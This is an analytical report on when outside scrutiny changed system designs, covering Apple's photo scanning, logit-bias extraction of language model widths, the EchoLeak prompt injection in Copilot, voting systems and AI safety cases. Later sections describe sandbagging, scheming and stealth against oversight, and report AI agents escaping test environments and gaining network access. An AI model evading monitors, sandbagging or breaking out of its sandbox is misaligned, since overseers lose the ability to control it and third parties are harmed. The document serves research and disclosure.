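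The collisions therefore showed that one component was easy to fool, but they did not break the whole system. Outsiders could not test the second function, so they had to rely on Apple's claims about how well it worked.

### Why Apple dropped the plan

Most of the opposition concerned what governments might do with the system. A government could demand that Apple add hashes of political images to the phone's database, and users would have no way of noticing because the phone could not identify what the hashes represented. Apple promised to refuse any such demand and to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. The Boston University critique argued that Apple's privacy claims were unconvincing without mechanisms to hold it to account, and proposed cryptographic ones.

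*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the objections. Its 14 authors included Whitfield Diffie, Matt Blaze, Bruce Schneier, Vanessa Teague and Carmela Troncoso, all of whom had criticised or designed other public systems. They argued that scanning on the device removes the boundary between what people share and what they keep private. Apple limited scanning to known abuse images and to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but these were policy choices that a new list or a software update could undo. They also warned that offenders could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to avoid it.

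"Bugs in Our Pockets" appeared in October 2021, six weeks after Apple had paused its plan to scan customers' photos for child sexual abuse material, so the paper can't have caused the pause. Apple announced the pause on 3 September and cited feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others. In December 2022 it said it had abandoned the scanning, and on the same day it offered customers end-to-end encryption for their stored photos. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for privacy and child safety at Apple, wrote to a campaign group and gave two reasons that critics had been raising for two years. Scanning would create new openings for data thieves, and searching for one kind of content would invite demands to search for others.

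The political objections probably mattered more than the collisions, since Apple could have replaced NeuralHash and its later explanation did not mention the function's weaknesses. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) describes three separate changes that Apple announced together. One of them used software on the phone to detect nudity in pictures sent to or by children. That software could also make mistakes, but Apple released the feature in December 2021, keeping the on-device analysis after dropping a plan to notify the parents of younger children.

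The extraction may still have affected the timing of the pause, which came two weeks later. It gave reporters a simple demonstration of a system that was otherwise hard to explain. Not everyone welcomed the outcome, and in 2024 survivors of child abuse sued Apple for failing to detect images of them.

### Reading a language model's width from its answers

Apple's matching function was on every customer's phone, where a skilled programmer could access it. The companies that run large language models keep them on their own servers, and by 2024 they often refused to say how big the models were. Two teams found that they could learn some of this information through ordinary queries.

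A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer then turns these numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Each token's score is a fixed combination of the h numbers, so the scores cannot vary freely.

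A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens might produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4) for one prompt and (2, 1, 5, 5) for another. A third prompt might give (3, 5, 11, 18), which is seven times the first list minus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two. An outsider can therefore find a model's width by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists.

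In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on open models whose width they knew. Because of rounding errors, no list is a perfect mixture of earlier ones, so they used a standard calculation to measure how much each independent direction contributes. For a model with a width of 2,048, the contributions fell sharply after the 2,047th. The same data also reveal the last layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

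Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. An outsider could use the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already the most likely. Converting scores to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the difference between two tokens in the same answer stays the same. By subtracting the bias, the outsider could work out how the four original scores compared with the top one, then repeat the process with the next four.

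With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed to them but asked them not to publish.

In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of that number in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had discovered the method independently at the University of Southern California. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers tend to use powers of two and errors would push the measurement up. The guess may be wrong, but their work shows that an agreement with one group of researchers does not stop another group from measuring and publishing the same information.

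### The interface changes and their cost

Most of the Carlini study's researchers worked for Google DeepMind, and one worked for OpenAI. Google's PaLM 2 was among the affected models, so this was not purely outside research. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timetable. They notified the affected companies in December 2023 and allowed the usual 90 days. Google changed its interface at the end of that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before publication.

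Both companies restricted the use of token biases together with log probabilities, which was one of the defences the paper proposed. OpenAI's change broke a developer's program, and the developer reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum, that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the log probabilities it returned. The timing, the match with the paper's proposal and this independent report are together very strong evidence that the paper led to the changes.

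The attack was still possible after the change, but it became more expensive because it needed many more queries. Someone who sees only the chosen token can still work out the scores by adjusting the bias until another token overtakes it. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the bias feature would be effective, but that customers would lose a useful tool. OpenAI still offers the feature on some models. Anthropic did not need to make a change because it had never offered it.

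Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in the leak. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should leave it open so that outsiders could audit them and customers could check whether they were still getting the model they had paid for. The model's last layer acts as a signature. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the company has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes too, the company has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it.

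Log probabilities are useful for this even without the bias feature. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin) describes a method that can detect a changed model by repeatedly requesting a single token. The method works only while companies supply log probabilities. A developer who asked about their absence from Google's Gemini 3 models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) was told that it was intentional but was given no reason, so there are no grounds for attributing it to the 2024 studies.

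*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the technique by using the curved shape the scores trace out, as well as the number of directions, to look for a bottleneck one layer further down.

### Two repairs in 2025

Later outside tests led to changes in AI assistants that people were already using. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and documents. An outsider could send an email containing instructions that Copilot would later follow, extracting private information without the worker clicking on anything. Aim published the flaw in June under the name EchoLeak, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft thanked Aim, said it had updated its products and reported that no customers had been affected. The fix took about five months, partly because Microsoft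 found related problems after its first attempt. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

The second flaw was in how assistants send their answers over the internet, in small encrypted pieces as the model writes them. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft showed that somebody watching the traffic could often tell from these whether a conversation was about a particular sensitive topic. They tested 28 models from various companies and told the companies before publishing.

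OpenAI began adding random text of varying length to the pieces. Its documentation describes this as a defence against such attacks. Developers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, made a similar change to its own service, and the researchers confirmed that their attack on it was no longer practical. Mistral and xAI also introduced defences, but some other companies had not when the study came out.

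## The conditions under which scrutiny changed a design

Companies and governments often responded differently to the same evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI added a defence after the Whisper Leak tests, but some other companies that received the findings had not done so when the study came out. California restricted its Diebold voting machines in 2007, while Georgia kept using the same models for another twelve years. Comparing the cases helps to show which conditions were necessary for a change and which were incidental.

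### The cases compared

In this table, "an agreed test of failure" means makers and critics accepted the same standard for deciding whether the system had failed. "Legal safety" means researchers could do and publish the work without a serious risk of a lawsuit. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Artefact available | Agreed test of failure | Repeatable break | Timing | Decision-maker | Alternative | Legal safety | Result |
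|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow and SIKE | Specification and code | Yes | Yes | Before standardisation | NIST | Other candidates | Yes | Eliminated |
| Dual EC, 2007 | Published standard | No | Only with substitute points | After issue | NIST | Three other generators | Yes | Kept until 2013 |
| TLS 1.3 | Public drafts | Yes | Yes | Draft stage | IETF working group | Small repair | Yes | Fixed in the next draft |
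| TETRA | Ciphers extracted from a radio | Disputed | Yes | Decades after deployment | ETSI | Newer ciphers | No guarantee | Ciphers published, old radios still in use |
| Diebold, California | Code and machines, on the state's orders | Disputed | Yes | In use | Secretary of state | Paper ballots | Yes | Tight restrictions |
| Diebold, Georgia | The same public reports | Disputed | Yes | In use | State officials | Paper ballots | Yes | Used until 2019 |
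| ImageCast X, Georgia | Equipment, under a court order | No | Yes, but sealed | In use | State officials | Maker's update | Partial | Update delayed for years |
| Nedap | Machines obtained by campaigners | No | Yes | In use | Dutch government | Paper ballots | No guarantee | Withdrawn |
| Swiss Post, 2019 | Leaked copy of restricted code | Yes | Yes | Before wider use | Chancellery and Swiss Post | Post and polling stations | Partial | Suspended, later redesigned |
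| iVote, New South Wales | Related Swiss code | Disputed | Yes | During an election | Electoral commission | Emergency patch | Partial | Patched, used until 2021 |
| Contact tracing, Germany | Published protocols | No | No | Before launch | Government, Apple and Google | Apple and Google's system | Yes | Decentralised |
| Contact tracing, France | Published protocol | No | One feature only | Before launch | Government | Apple and Google's system | Yes | Central server kept |
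| Apple photo scanning | Specification, plus an extracted function | No | One component only | Before launch | Apple | No scanning on the phone | No guarantee | Abandoned |
| Microsoft face classifier | Online service | No | Yes | In use | Microsoft | Retraining | No guarantee | Large fall in errors |
| OpenAI's log probabilities | Online service | No | Yes | In use | OpenAI | Restricting one feature | By permission | Attack made costlier |

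### Access, publication and legal safety

Researchers needed some artefact to examine, but it did not have to be a published design. Diebold never willingly published its code, yet a leaked copy gave researchers their main argument for paper records. Midnight Blue had to extract TETRA's ciphers from a radio. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers without seeing the code.

Publishing a design was not enough to change it, either. The Dual EC standard was public, and a warning about it was public from 2007, but NIST kept the generator for six more years. France published its contact-tracing protocol and then resisted a letter from more than 400 specialists. The main advantage of publication is that outsiders can check later versions. They can test each new version of Swiss Post's code, whereas Halderman and Springall could not check whether Dominion's update had repaired the flaws they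 had reported.

Legal risk probably matters more than the cases in the table suggest. Researchers helped to change several designs without any guarantee of legal safety, but the table includes only those who went ahead. In 2008, a New Jersey county dropped its plan for an outside examination when Sequoia threatened legal action, so that study produced no findings to compare.

### Who has to prove what

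A repeatable break was neither necessary nor sufficient for a design to change. Georgia's election officials were shown several and changed little for years. Apple gave up its photo scanning although nobody had broken the whole system, and Germany changed the design of its contact-tracing app before the app existed.

How much a break matters seems to depend on who has the burden of proof. NIST rejected the signature scheme Picnic partly because it could not estimate the scheme's security with confidence. In that contest, serious doubt counted against the design. With Dual EC, the burden fell on the critics, even though the evidence against it was arguably stronger than the evidence against Picnic.

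An agreed test of failure helps because it settles in advance some of the argument over whether a finding counts as a failure. The TLS working group had stated what its handshake should guarantee, so it was hard to dismiss a sequence of messages that violated the guarantee. Such a test can also protect a weak design for a while. After the first attack on Rainbow, its designers could reply that their parameters still met NIST's target, and the scheme survived until the second attack. Agreement isn't essential, however. Microsoft improved its classifier without any accepted limit on how far error rates could differ by skin colour.

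France's contact-tracing app shows that the size of the change critics demand matters. The government refused to give up its central server, but it corrected the app for uploading more contacts than it had promised. Critics could judge the app against the government's own promise, and the correction did not change the system's design.

### Decision-makers and alternatives

In every success, somebody with the power to change the system was willing to use it. Calling officials willing because they acted would be circular, so the claim is more useful if it rests on facts that were visible beforehand. Bowen had promised a review of California's machines before anyone knew what it would find. NIST's staff lacked an elliptic-curve specialist and deferred to the NSA years before the leak. In Georgia, the official who had to approve a repair had certified the original system.

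Manufacturers sometimes ignore reports of flaws when they are free to do so. The consumer-robot study *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes attempts to report flaws to three manufacturers and criticizes manufacturers for declining to fix flaws even after a warning. Channels for reporting flaws in such robots are poorly developed. The study mentions no certifier that could have kept the robots off the market, as the Swiss Chancellery could refuse a voting system.

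Withdrawing a system also seems to require a workable alternative, though the alternative may be to do without the system. The Dutch went back to paper, Swiss voters could vote by post, and Apple could choose not to scan photos on the phone. But having an alternative does not by itself bring about change. NIST had three other generators, all much faster than Dual EC, and France could have used the same system as Germany.

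Designs are easier to change when criticism comes early. Early scrutiny greatly helped TLS 1.3, but Dual EC was published even though critics had already spoken up. Late criticism can also succeed if the fallback is good enough, as when the Dutch withdrew voting machines that recorded 90 per cent of the country's votes.

The cases therefore suggest that scrutiny changes a design only when researchers have access to something testable, a decision-maker has both the power and a reason to act, and the change is practical for that decision-maker. Publication, an agreed test, a break, early timing and legal safety each make a change more likely. An agreed test and a break are especially effective together, because a decision-maker who has publicly accepted the test then has to justify leaving the design unchanged when it fails.

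### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Researchers have also studied the disclosure of thousands of ordinary software flaws, which usually leads to a patch rather than a redesign. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that finding these flaws produced a measurable benefit. If people were using up a limited stock of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as the program aged.

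He started with 1,678 flaws from a public database and could estimate when 1,391 of them had entered the software. He found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis biased in favour of disclosure implied that half of the flaws would remain undiscovered after roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years.

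Rescorla then asked when a well-meaning finder should report a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it leads to attacks on people who are slow to install the fix. Staying silent causes harm only if a criminal finds the same flaw, in which case there is a period of secret attacks followed by the public ones. If p is the chance of such a rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

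p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

If the public attacks would cost $100 million and the secret ones $20 million, disclosing the flaw costs $100 million for certain. Keeping it secret has an expected cost of p × $120 million, where p is the probability that someone else finds it. Disclosure is therefore better only if p is above 83 per cent, and Rescorla thought p was usually small.

The result depends heavily on the public harm. When Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, customers had nothing to install, so publishing the flaw afterwards exposed hardly anyone. If the public harm is zero, any chance of rediscovery justifies disclosure. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would strengthen the case for disclosure. He also excluded research into new kinds of flaw, and he left out any pressure on makers from embarrassment because he knew of no good data on it. His argument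 therefore has little bearing on the redesigns and changed rules in the table.

His assumption about rediscovery is also open to question. In a mailing-list thread, Rescorla (2004) conceded that there had not been enough study of how often people independently find the same bug. Three groups found the Swiss shuffle flaw within weeks of one another, and two teams separately worked out how to measure GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. These are famous cases and may be unusual, but they suggest that rediscovery can be likely when several specialists start examining the same system.

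In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on a single free operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers make security a priority. They used its archive of code changes to work out when each flaw entered the code. Their data covered 140 flaws over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the first version they studied. In the final version, 61 per cent of the code had not changed since that first version.

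Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which is good evidence of a slow decline. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old flaws to be found, and about a third were still undiscovered at the end of the period, according to an estimate from a statistical model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD became statistically significant only after six years, and two of Rescorla's four programs had been available for about three years. But the other two, Windows NT and Solaris, had been out for nearly seven years and still showed no decline, so the attention that OpenBSD's developers gave to security may explain the difference. Neither study measured how hard people were looking, so fewer reports could mean that fewer flaws remained or that searchers had lost interest.

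Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newly written code was not necessarily safer. Scrutiny seems to improve code that goes unchanged for a long time, but much of today's software changes more quickly.

### Does publication speed up repairs?

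In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether publicly disclosing a flaw makes companies patch it sooner. They estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1 per cent chance of patching a flaw each day, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, that would fall to about 27 days.

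Simply comparing published and unpublished flaws would be misleading, because finders may report the worst ones privately and makers tend to fix the worst ones first. The estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. Their data come from the early 2000s, and they measured when patches were released, not whether customers installed them. Still, their study is the best support for the common belief that the threat of publication gives outsiders some leverage.

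More recent figures vary widely. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) examined 3,362 flaws in Java software and found that developers had patched 81.6 per cent before disclosure. They were slow to respond to flaws that became public first, particularly minor ones. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of Python packages in which about 41 per cent of the flaws were fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. It also cites a larger analysis in which 26.4 per cent of flaws were still unpatched 30 days after they became public. About 7 per cent of the fixes in that analysis were incomplete, which is a good reason to let outsiders test them.

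Repeating the work of Arora and colleagues with open records would be difficult today. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public evidence on 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. They found a patch date for only 15.7 per cent of the flaws and found no dates for when makers were told about them, so nobody can calculate from these records how long makers took to respond.

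AI has made flaws easier to find, but has not yet made repairs much faster overall. According to the November 2026 review *SoK* (2026), Google's Chrome browser took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system were fixed in 16 to 26 days. Maintainers who received reports in bulk fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the reported flaws, and the share was similarly low before language models. Chrome has a large paid staff and many of the other maintainers do not, so a decision-maker needs the capacity to act as well as the power and willingness to do so.

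### Heartbleed

Open code can go unread for years, even when much of the web relies on it. In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw had been in released versions since March 2012, and anyone could have inspected the faulty lines.

The flaw was in a feature for checking that a connection was still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. A few lines of code that compared the two lengths fixed the flaw.

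Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Afterward, large technology companies began paying for work on it and similar projects. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes a month had tripled, and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The number of known flaws rose because people had started looking for them, so the increase did not mean that OpenSSL was becoming less secure.

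Heartbleed weakens the assumption that code is safe because many people could have read it. OpenSSL's users mostly assumed that somebody else had checked the code, whereas a competition such as NIST's gives experts a reason to attack a design. The case for publication still holds, because Heartbleed's discoverers worked outside the project and open code made their job easier.

### Who pays for openness

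Swire identified three assumptions behind the argument for openness: disclosure gives attackers little help, it improves the defences, and the better defences reach everyone who needs them. The third assumption often fails, as it did when Georgia put off Dominion's fix for the flaw that revealed the order of ballots. Once the flaw was known, people in Georgia were worse off than people in places that had fixed it.

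Open-source projects have a related problem because their fixes are public. An attacker who watches the code can notice a security fix and work out the flaw before most users hear that they need to update.

Delaying publication also has drawbacks. While Midnight Blue held back its TETRA findings so that users could prepare, most people who relied on the radios could not judge the risk. But faster publication does not necessarily help users. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical software flaws, found that the time between registering a flaw and publishing it had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, without a matching improvement in repairs.

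Weak reports take time from the people who have to fix the real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, received seven bounty submissions within 16 hours in January 2026. ITPro reported that some described genuine bugs but none was a vulnerability. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg had tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. Few admitted to using AI after the first reports, and anyone he banned could open another account. He ended the bounty programme that month.

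Better tools reduce this problem but do not remove it. In a later batch of 45 findings, curl's maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, but they still had to read all 45. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation that receives reports faster than it can deal with them. In the model, the backlog itself becomes a source of risk, and finding more flaws may stop improving security. This result is theoretical, but the low repair rates for bulk reports are consistent with it.

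Outside researchers are often paid little for this work. Open Privacy received 2,500 francs of the Swiss rewards for finding flaws that helped to stop a national voting system. Google paid Reardon no bounty for finding the leak of contact-tracing data. Universities and research grants cover much of the cost, so outside scrutiny tends to go where academics can publish an interesting result. Useful but routine work, such as checking a supplier's third update, rarely produces one.

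### The cases nobody recorded

The table contains systems in which someone found a flaw and the dispute became well known, which makes scrutiny look more productive than it is. The table leaves out researchers who searched for months without success, reports that a company ignored and the finder never published, and flaws that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out fixes that companies made without announcing them, which would make scrutiny look more effective if anyone could count them.

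Newer data have the same gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied companies with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and counted the flaws they disclosed. It notes that a shortage of repair capacity may be delaying the disclosure of other flaws the companies have found. If so, the published counts understate the number of flaws the model found.

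Complete groups of cases are more reliable evidence than famous examples. NIST published every first-round submission, so Bernstein could calculate a failure rate for the whole group. Swiss Post disclosed how many reports its 2019 test produced and how many it confirmed. Very few other cases have such totals, so the conditions above describe what separated known successes from known failures but cannot show how likely new research is to change anything.

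Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 15, including five that the first team also found. The second team found a quarter of the flaws on the first team's list. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60, and the two teams together have missed about 30. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. It also can't account for a flaw like the one in SIKE, which a team would have found only if someone on it thought to apply a little-known theorem from 1997.

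## What outsiders can check in AI system cards and safety cases

Outside researchers have changed designs only when they had something to test. AI companies' system cards and safety cases describe many tests, but outsiders can repeat only some of them, and many of the conclusions depend on evidence that the companies keep private.

### What the documents contain

A system card is mainly a record of test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its 2026 models, compares them with competitors' models and discusses whether test material had leaked into their training data. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that the card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release.

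Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also describes an outside group's tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would deceive its users or developers, scheme when scheming was an effective strategy, or sabotage other models. The group judged the model about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

In a risk report, a company also makes a case for how large a particular risk is. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed such reports with inside access.

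A safety case sets out the whole argument for considering a system safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In older safety-critical industries, engineers often draw the argument as a diagram and maintain it throughout the system's life, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

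The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. That argument fails once the model is capable enough. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI therefore has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Either claim is usually harder for outsiders to check than a claim that the model fails a test.

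### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. It was still working on a framework for them.

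OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company relies on at each stage from training to release. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

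OpenAI tightened its rules after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The immediate cause was an accident rather than outside criticism of a document. OpenAI also runs the reviews itself and decides whether the evidence is good enough. A full safety case could improve those decisions even if OpenAI kept it private, but outsiders could not then examine it.

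### Which claims an outsider can test

The claims in these documents fall into three groups, according to what someone with only public access can do about them.

| Claim | Group | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on Google DeepMind's published scheming tests | Repeatable | Run the tests again |
| Hostile retraining does not make OpenAI's gpt-oss highly dangerous | Repeatable | Repeat the retraining, at considerable cost |
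| A scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm | Logic only | Check the reasoning and look for counterexamples |
| Anthropic's models reach some of their best benchmark scores | Private evidence | Try a different setup, which may give a different score |
| Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber-attacks | Private evidence | Probe the released model, within its safeguards |
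| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds | Private evidence | Ask for a demonstration |

Some tests are repeatable in principle but require more resources than most researchers have. Anyone can download gpt-oss, retrain it for harmful purposes, and test how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this before release, and it explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because repeating the work would have taken so many resources. The assessors could recommend changes to the experiment, but they did not produce an independent result.

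The Astra claim is also hard to test because the public model's safeguards are meant to block the kind of requests that would show how good it is at hacking. A researcher who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's hacking ability.

Private evidence varies in quality. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI disclosed that a research agent gained limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a misconfigured naming service. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. A company has little reason to invent such a delay, so the account is more believable than a general assurance that monitoring works. But outsiders cannot confirm the times or find out how many incidents the monitors missed.

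### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They did not try to show that the model had no such goals, which would have been much harder.

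The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and here the model would have to match the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about itself and its circumstances, such as who is watching it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

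The first branch of the argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. The second is that at least one of these is missing. If both branches are true, severe harm is impossible, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the branches are true.

DeepMind supported the first branch with earlier publications and its own threat analysis. For the second, it used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The tests were stand-ins for real deployment, and DeepMind published them so others could use them.

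Testing for two abilities provides a smaller margin of safety if both sets of tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the stealth tests missed a real ability, and the same chance for the awareness tests. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets failed is 1 per cent. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could fool both sets. If there were a 5 per cent chance of that, the risk of a double failure would be at least 5 per cent, however many tests DeepMind added. The margin also disappears if a model can cause severe harm without one of the two abilities.

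### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

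The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid adopting one another's opinions. They then checked its logic step by step, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, or structured arguments against the original.

The reviewers' most basic complaint was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, the company had described it as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, and had left society to decide what qualified. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

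DeepMind also had not supplied a system model, meaning a description of what it was declaring safe. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise.

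### The CrowdStrike counterexample

DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this claim and offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that Barrett and colleagues put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

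In each accident, someone with access to an important system made a change without needing to hide it, and the normal checks failed to catch it.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. If severe harm instead means significant harm to humanity, CrowdStrike may not qualify either. DeepMind could also reply that planning a disaster is different from causing one by accident, because a schemer has to know which change will get through and what that change will do.

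Even so, the reviewers' objection seems logically right to me. A model that needs only one approved change may need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed, but no one can determine how much less because the definition is missing. DeepMind and the reviewers had no agreed test of failure like the one that was so useful in the analysis of TLS 1.3.

### How strongly the tests supported the case

The reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They thought the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked them in deployment.

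They did not put numbers on these judgements in the main text because the estimates were highly subjective and many of the test results overlapped. The two reviewers who made the estimates found the process a useful discipline but got little from the numbers.

One counter-case develops the objection to the tests. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, its awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and its stealth tests were less independent of one another than readers might assume from their number. Another concerns human oversight. An AI model can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can check, and tired or hurried staff may trust its work by default. The third is that aviation, car and nuclear regulators do not accept product tests alone and also want evidence about how the maker works.

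The safety case was also likely to stop holding as models improved. Developers want their models to understand their circumstances better because this makes them more useful, and some of the skills behind stealth are useful too. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

The reviewers applied a demanding standard, judging the case as if a high-stakes deployment depended on it, although they did not know whether one had. Some of their findings concern departures from a particular format for safety cases, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the method they used. But the need to define "severe harm" does not depend on that format. The reviewers also praised DeepMind's clear argument and published tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

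The review identified defeaters (reasons to doubt steps of the argument) that DeepMind had not adequately answered. It was not a break, since nobody showed Gemini 2.5 Pro scheming.

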